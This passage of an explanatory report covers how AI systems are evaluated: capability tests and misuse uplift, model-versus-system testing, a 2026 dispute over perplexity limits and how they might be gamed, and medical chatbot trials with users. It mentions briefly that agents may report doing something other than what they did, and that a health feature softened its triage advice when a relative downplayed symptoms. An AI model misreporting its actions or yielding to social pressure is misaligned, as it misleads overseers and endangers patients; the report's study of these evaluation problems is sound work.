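That calculation assumes that the attacker uses the model just as the evaluators did. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release of that Anthropic model, raises the concern that outside testers with limited access may fail to bring out a dangerous capability. Users have much more time and can apply techniques invented after the test. Attackers may also add tools or, if the developer has released the model for download, train it further. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were not on track to fill their role in such safety commitments.

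A model that cannot carry out an attack may still help a person do it, since a novice may need help with only one step. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simulation to measure this, in which novices attempt the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. This is a user study because it scores the novices. A test of the model alone can rule out attacks the model would have to carry out by itself, but ruling out help to people takes stronger evidence about how they would use the model.

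### From model to AI system

An AI system adds other parts to a model, such as a search through company documents, filters on what goes in and out, and tools that let it act. Singapore AISI gives an example of how the effects of one weakness change as developers add these parts. A general-purpose model might make up a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with the same tendency might make up a refund policy, and if it can also issue payments, it might send the wrong refund.

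A model tested alone can perform better or worse than the system it is part of. Suppose a model answers 95% of refund questions correctly when given the right policy, but the system's search finds that policy only 80% of the time. If the model always answers wrongly without the policy, the system answers 76% correctly. The system can also do better than the model. If the model includes private data in 2% of its answers and a filter blocks 90% of those, the system leaks data in 0.2%.

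Singapore AISI advises evaluators to use the system as its users would, with the same memory, tools and filters. They should also isolate the test from live services, so that an error doesn't send anybody real money. If the system has to follow fixed steps, evaluators can check whether it took them in the right order. If an agent chooses its own steps, it is better to check the end result, such as whether the right file changed, because the agent may reach the goal by another route. Evaluators should also compare what the agent did with what it reported doing.

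This realism makes results harder to compare. A bank's chatbot and an airline's chatbot have different documents, tools and rules, so they might not be equally good even if both score 90%.

An experiment from May 2026 suggests that testing models and the software around them separately, then combining the best of each, can fail. Researchers combined three leading models with four *scaffolds*, the layers of instructions and software around a model. They scored 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced each one. One criterion was verification support, which is how much help users get in checking an answer. A scaffold designed to provide this help raised one model's score on that criterion to the maximum but left another's unchanged.

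The scaffold's effect depended on the model. If models and scaffolds each contributed a fixed amount, the same scaffold would have helped both models, except where a score was already at the maximum. The sample was small, about 15 transcripts for each combination if the researchers divided them evenly, but the difference between the two models was large. The scores measure the help in the transcripts, not whether users would have caught more errors.

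The same researchers also examined 16 benchmarks of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. None measured verification support. A developer who used them to choose a model would not have learned from them that the scaffold worked with one model and not another.

This means thorough testing requires many more tests. Testing three models and four scaffolds separately takes seven tests, but testing every combination takes twelve. With ten models and twenty scaffolds, the totals are 30 and 200. The researchers propose comparing models inside the same fixed scaffold. This takes fewer tests and makes the comparison fair, but the ranking might change in a different scaffold. A company that has already chosen its scaffold can avoid this problem by testing the candidate models inside it.

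### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, researchers at leading AI companies disagreed about whether a measure of the model alone could help set the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin, they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit and suggest perplexity as the shared measure.

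Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models predict one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.69 and the perplexity 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better predictions lower both the loss and the perplexity.

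OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it had fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

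One attraction of the measure is that nobody has to know in advance which danger to test for, whereas a test of biological knowledge can't detect a hacking risk. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Pachocki proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

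In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when the network has learned to predict text. It doesn't reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as writing code, so it covers even less than the finished model.

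Models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives a fuller set of figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
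|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable.

The same pattern appears in other models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that in that period, starting in April 2024, the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that other methods could overtake laws that assume progress comes from larger-scale pretraining.

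Pretraining has become more important again since then. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, so a limit on loss would now restrict something that is changing quickly. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the limit pushed companies to work harder on other methods.

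Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second looks much closer to Pachocki's range, although its predictions are no better. Davidmanheim raises this problem about Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage would remove this distortion.

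Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the perplexity limit was in force, then advance quickly once it was lifted.

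Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, alongside other measures, because they think that AI progress urgently needs to slow and that the rules could improve over time. Pachocki anticipated part of Kaplan's objection. The proposal mentions "other measurements" besides perplexity and lists advances outside pretraining among its weaknesses. Pachocki and Kaplan therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

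A limit on perplexity only has to give warning in time, and neither side needs perplexity to certify that a model is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would use adversarial tests of models in a similar way, to track what new systems enable attackers to do so that others can prepare defences. But a warning measure has to change when the danger does, and pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3. A limit would therefore also need a measure of the finished model, taken after reinforcement learning and with the tools that make it most capable.

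## Testing people and AI together

A jobseeker who uses the application tool chooses what to paste in, asks for changes and decides which sentences to keep, so the letter the employer receives is the work of both. A user study can test the person and the tool together and give the pair one score. That score is most informative alongside the scores that the person and the tool each get alone.

A person and an AI tool together can score higher than either does alone, as they did when the X-ray tool flagged nodules that the radiologist had missed. They can also score lower than the tool alone, because the person may leave out part of the question or reject a correct answer. When testers evaluate the tool alone, they give it the whole question and score its answer directly.

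### A trial of medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this drop in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.) The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work through medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose the healthcare service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice.

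Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, and collected 600 answers from each of the four groups. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

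| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the people with a model as no better than the control group, but they were significantly worse at naming conditions. Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, reports success rates of more than 40% for the control group and about 35% for the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service. About 43% of all those choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

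The 60-point drop in naming conditions may overstate what the users lost. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that replies with a list of five has more chances to match the doctors' list. List length can't explain the drop of about 12 points in choosing a service, because everyone had to pick exactly one. For Llama 3, that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

### Where the information was lost

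Users did not always give the model the information it needed. When Bean and colleagues searched the conversations, they found that GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of them, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, all far below the same models' rates when given the full scenario. The researchers then read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

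A small omission could change the advice people received. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, which is fair because the messages were very similar, but a doctor would also have asked how the headache started.

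More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including one who led Llama 3 back to the right answer after it had misread the symptoms.

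### The joint result as a chain

For the pair to succeed in this way, the user has to supply the facts, the model has to answer correctly, and the user has to recognise the answer and act on it. The probability that all three happen is

P(success) = P(facts) × P(answer | facts) × P(action | facts and answer)

The vertical bar means "given". P(answer | facts) is therefore the model's accuracy among users who supplied the facts, not among all users.

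Suppose 70% of users supply the facts the model needs, the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, and 60% of the users who get a correct answer act on it. User and model together succeed in 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 37.8% of cases, although the model would score 90% if tested alone. A model that never erred would raise the joint success rate to only 42%, while getting the original model to ask better questions, so that 90% of users supply the facts, would raise it to 48.6%.

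The multiplication is exact only if each probability comes from the cases that got through the previous step. Evaluators who multiply figures from three separate studies could easily get the wrong result. Suppose half the users are careful, and 90% of them supply the facts and 90% act on a correct answer, while for the other half the figures are 50% and 30%. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but the joint figure is now 43.2%, because people who supply the facts are also more likely to act on a correct answer.

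The formula also counts only the cases in which every step succeeds. A case may still end well after a step fails, because the user already knows what to do or the model guesses correctly with facts missing. If 20% of the cases with a failed step end well, the total in the original example rises from 37.8% to about 50%. A conversation can also return to an earlier step, as when the model's question prompts the user to mention another symptom.

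Bean and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for the last step. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained one. So at most about half of the people whose model had mentioned a relevant condition named one themselves. The share is lower if some participants found the answer without the model's help.

### The same questions with and without the AI

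*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared a chatbot alone, people alone and the two together on ordinary benchmark questions. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some workers could go straight to the chatbot, while others had to try each question themselves first. Workers received $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

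The gap between the AI's scores alone and its joint scores with people depended heavily on how the researchers tested the AI alone. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as is usual, its scores differed from the joint scores by 21 percentage points on average. When it could answer freely, as it would for a user, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the gap therefore came from an unrealistic test of the AI. The rest remained even though the AI and the pair answered the same questions.

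Tested without users, GPT-4o beat the smaller model by 25 points. Its lead shrank to 9 points when users went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. A company that relied on the 25-point gap to decide whether to pay for the larger model could badly overestimate what its customers would gain.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user typing the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Many people asked a related but ambiguous question, for instance by leaving a number out of a maths problem. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user and GPT-4o together got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them, so in most cases the user had no correct answer to accept or reject. In the medical trial,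 by contrast, about half or more of the failures came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The difference may arise because a maths question has one answer, which the user can match to an option, while the medical chatbots gave several suggestions to choose from.

Users also sometimes improved on the AI's results. With GPT-4o, the pair did worse than the AI alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the smaller model, the pair did worse on 39% and better on 44%. A weaker model makes more mistakes for a user to catch. Users also usually did better with the chatbot than without it. When people tried a question first, using the AI led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

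These participants were paid small sums to answer someone else's questions, and people may describe their own problems more fully. Still, the study shows that testing the AI and the person separately is a poor substitute for testing them together. Even predictions from a statistical model that combined their separate accuracies on each question had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with their joint accuracy.

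### Simulated users

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, many developers use a language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o their own scenarios, telling it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and having it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing a service, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

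One reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people differ in what they leave out and whom they trust. The simulator also had the scenario in its prompt, with instructions to put it into plain language, so it probably forgot less than a person would. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, which may help it recognise a good answer.

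Chang and colleagues tried to build a better simulator by training GPT-4o on real conversations that covered 60% of their questions. They tested it on the remaining questions by comparing the accuracy of simulated and real users on each one.

| Method of predicting the joint accuracy | Correlation, users of GPT-4o | Correlation, users of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
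| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator made too few human mistakes and predicted results with real people less accurately than testing the AI alone. Training helped considerably, but for the smaller model the trained simulator was only slightly better than testing the AI alone. It also needed thousands of real conversations to learn from, and the researchers tested it on the same subjects and two chatbots. A developer with a new product for a different task would not have such data.

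Results from other studies are mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents, is more favourable. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style rated AI assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. That could be enough to narrow down a long list of assistants. But the correlation only measures agreement about ratings, and a user can give a high rating to a conversation that led to a bad decision.

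*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. The simulations underestimated the AI's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so a developer couldn't correct every score by the same amount. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer relying on them might overlook those speakers' difficulties.

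A simulation can also give the wrong explanation for a result. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, ran 2,000 simulated conversations in which the two sides' goals partly conflicted, such as salary negotiations, and repeated the set-up with 290 people. The simulated user's personality strongly affected the simulated results. With real people, the AI's design mattered much more, particularly whether it showed its reasoning. The mix of participants may explain part of this difference. Only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, compared with half of the simulated users, so an effect of that trait would be hard to detect in the human study.

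### Newer models and real symptoms

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Their participants were also only acting as patients. Someone in real pain might describe it better than someone reading about it, or might be too frightened to type carefully.

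*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, for instance by asking the questions that doctors learn to ask. Among people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, these four were on average about 28% more accurate than the first.

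The versions differed in their instructions, so the gain came from better interviewing, not from a newer model. This is good evidence that developers can improve the step in which users supply the facts. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, not what users believed or did next, so the study can't show how much the better interviewing improved their decisions.

Newer models don't necessarily question patients well without being told to. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models in July 2026 on four scripted cases that begin with a vague message. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to none, but the models still didn't always ask the right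 questions. In one case, a patient who blamed food poisoning for vomiting was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin dose. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and with it only one did. This is a small demonstration with no real users, but it shows the same weakness as the conversations from 2024.

In some products made for health advice, the model's own advice has also been faulty. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, in more than half of the emergencies the feature advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It was also more likely to change its advice, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the scenario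 played down the symptoms. This test again involved no users, so people using the feature might do better or worse than these figures suggest.

Outside medicine, two studies of beginners in biology suggest different conclusions. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On many of the tests, beginners with this access roughly matched or beat the models alone. So people can get most of a model's ability out of it on at least some tasks.

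*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied beginners working in a physical laboratory, some of whom had access to a model. Those with a model got further through the procedures than those without one, but were no more likely to finish in the time allowed. Forty per cent of those with a model never uploaded an image to it, and those who used it more did no better. Laboratory work adds a step, because a person who understands the instructions still has to carry them out by hand.

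None of these studies repeats the comparison in Bean and colleagues' trial with a newer model, so nobody yet knows whether the gap has narrowed for medical advice. A completed trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, should help. According to its registry entry, 6,360 people each read a short case, guessed what was wrong and how soon to seek care, then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the same cases to models alone and to 33 doctors.

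The entry gives no results. The trial excludes people who finish too fast, but the limit is six minutes for the model group and three for the search group. If careless people tend to finish quickly, the stricter limit removes more of them from the model group and could make the model look better than it is. Another trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is recruiting participants to compare an ordinary chatbot with a structured one. Its designers want to fix two problems, that people describe their symptoms incompletely and that they misinterpret the advice.

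### Tools for experts

A company that sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals needs to test it with doctors rather than members of the public. Doctors know which facts matter and can spot an implausible answer, but they also turn down some sound advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how well 46 physicians handled a model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. They corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when the model was right, but gave up 35.4% of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

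Supporting citations made the physicians trust the model's advice more but made them worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. With a citation, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Whether citations help overall therefore depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the physician. A developer who measured only how often physicians accepted correct advice would see a large improvement and miss that they also followed wrong advice more often.

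Members of the public may find it harder still to tell good answers from bad. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three favourably. This is only weak evidence because there were so few raters, but it is a reason to score people's decisions in user studies, as well as how much they like the answers.

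## When better decisions do not show up as better outcomes

A better decision in the consulting room may not change whether a patient gets well. AI Consult is one of the few AI tools that researchers have followed from the advice it gives to the health of patients. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the work of its clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. The tool's results look good until the last step, patients' health, and it takes some statistics to see what, if anything, went wrong there.

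### The advice and what clinicians did with it

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, language models gave more accurate and safer answers than clinicians did to written Kenyan primary care cases of the kind Penda's clinics see. The study tested models alone, not AI Consult.

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice, and the tool commented on the notes so far. Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found no harmful advice. Of the outputs, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and the remaining case had too few notes to judge.

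*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review that found more harm. Physicians examined 1,469 uses of the same version from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. If that were the true rate, an audit of 99 outputs would find no harm only about once in 3,000 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The physicians may have applied a stricter standard, since they rated 78 of the 115 as minor concerns. The other 37 were major concerns, or 2.5% of the outputs, and at that rate about one in twelve audits of that size would find none.

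The review also found that clinicians changed nothing in 62% of cases, although the advice almost always agreed with local guidelines. In 118 cases, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. Clinicians included all or part of 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations in their final notes, but follow-up found no patients whom the harmful advice had hurt. An audit of the advice alone would have missed how often clinicians ignored good advice or adopted harmful advice.

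In many visits, clinicians never asked for advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. They warned that overconfident clinicians may not consult a tool that gives advice only when asked. In January 2025 Penda switched to a version that checks every visit in the background. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one is a warning the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

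### Fewer errors, judging by the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues report comparing 39,849 visits with and without it, but the true total is probably 39,579, because the paper's own table lists 20,589 visits in the AI group while OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Once the tool had been in place for a month, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without.

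These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error per 13.9 visits, which implies errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, just 4.3% of those whose clinicians lacked the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

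The gap between 57% and 4.3% still means that, even if every patient who stayed unwell had received the wrong treatment, more than nine in ten of the wrongly treated patients would have felt better within eight days. Someone with a cold, for example, recovers with or without an unnecessary antibiotic.

Another difficulty is that the raters worked from notes and did not see the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians for more detail, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers could get a better rating for the same care.

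An experiment with a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics suggests that this matters. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers wrote a care plan for a patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient and rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Academic physicians also rated both plans from the notes for 59 patients, chosen mostly because the clinic physician had seen serious problems or a large change between the plans.

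The academics found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had met those patients reported a drop of about 4 points, small enough to be due to chance. Laboratory tests also showed little benefit. For instance, the revised plans added 27 anaemia tests, and only one came back positive.

The academics may have better understood the long-term danger to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, who accounted for much of the disagreement. But the physicians at the clinic knew things about the patients that the notes left out, and a study that relied on the notes would have reported a clear success.

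Using a language model as the rater can distort the results further. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the Kenyan notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to about 22%. They suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A language model had already helped improve these notes, so another might rate them too highly.

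### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult. Researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

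Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. For an outcome this rare, that means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. The result is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1.

The researchers assigned clinicians rather than patients to groups because a clinician who has just seen a warning about an unnecessary antibiotic will probably remember it with the next patient, even if that patient is in the control group. Clinicians with the tool do seem to have learned from it during the 2025 rollout. The share of their visits in which the first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed at 45% to 50% among the other clinicians, whose alerts the system recorded but did not display.

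To allow for this grouping, the researchers planned for a design effect of 1.5, so their target of 9,000 patients would give about as much statistical precision as 6,000 independent ones.

Assigning clinicians to groups does not keep the groups completely separate. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics, and one clinician in the 2025 survey described a ripple effect on the notes of colleagues who did not have it. The trial also enrolled its first patients on 22 April, four days after the earlier rollout ended. If the researchers assigned clinicians afresh, many in the control group had just spent weeks using the tool and may have kept the habits they learned from it. Either effect would make the tool look less effective than it is.

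### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours using it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their table of patient characteristics suggests that it arose because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13% respectively. With only about six clinicians per clinic, random assignment can easily produce such imbalances.

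If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison mixes the tool's effect with the clinic's. This can reverse the result, as an example with two invented clinics shows.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

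The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend clinic A. This is Simpson's paradox, which also appeared in the example of the two translation firms with easy and hard documents. Adjusting for the clinician can matter too, because the raw rate counts every patient equally and a few busy clinicians with many failures can dominate it.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had been estimated separately. The adjusted ratio is still the fairer comparison, though it depends on the model being reasonable.

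Public accounts of the trial reported different figures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in failures. Both said the result was not significant, but readers who remembered only the numbers could form opposite impressions depending on which account they read.

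### Better notes and half-followed alerts

The improvement in notes was much clearer. In a panel's review of 2,000 visits, the tool raised the odds of a better rating by a factor of 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.68 for the completeness of the note and 1.71 for the treatment plan.

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare, as treatment failure is. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) describes clinicians with the tool as about 70% more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.74. If 80% of control notes had an appropriate diagnosis, the odds would be 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.74 gives about 7 to 1, or 87%, so clinicians with the tool would be only about 9% more likely to record one.

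Agweyu and colleagues found little clear change in the specific actions they counted. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the tool group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, which includes not getting antibiotics they didn't need. This comparison covers only 315 patients, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement or decline. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

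Some of the benefit may have been lost in how clinicians responded to alerts. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% completely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of these decisions unjustified, a problem that a more accurate model would do little to fix.

Coaching might get clinicians to act on the tool's advice more often. During the 2025 rollout, Penda appointed clinicians to encourage their colleagues and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, before this campaign, and 13% afterwards. Penda also improved the tool during the first month, so coaching may not explain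 all of the improvement. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives to follow the advice, so their result applies best to a clinic that makes the tool available and lets clinicians decide how to use it.

### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

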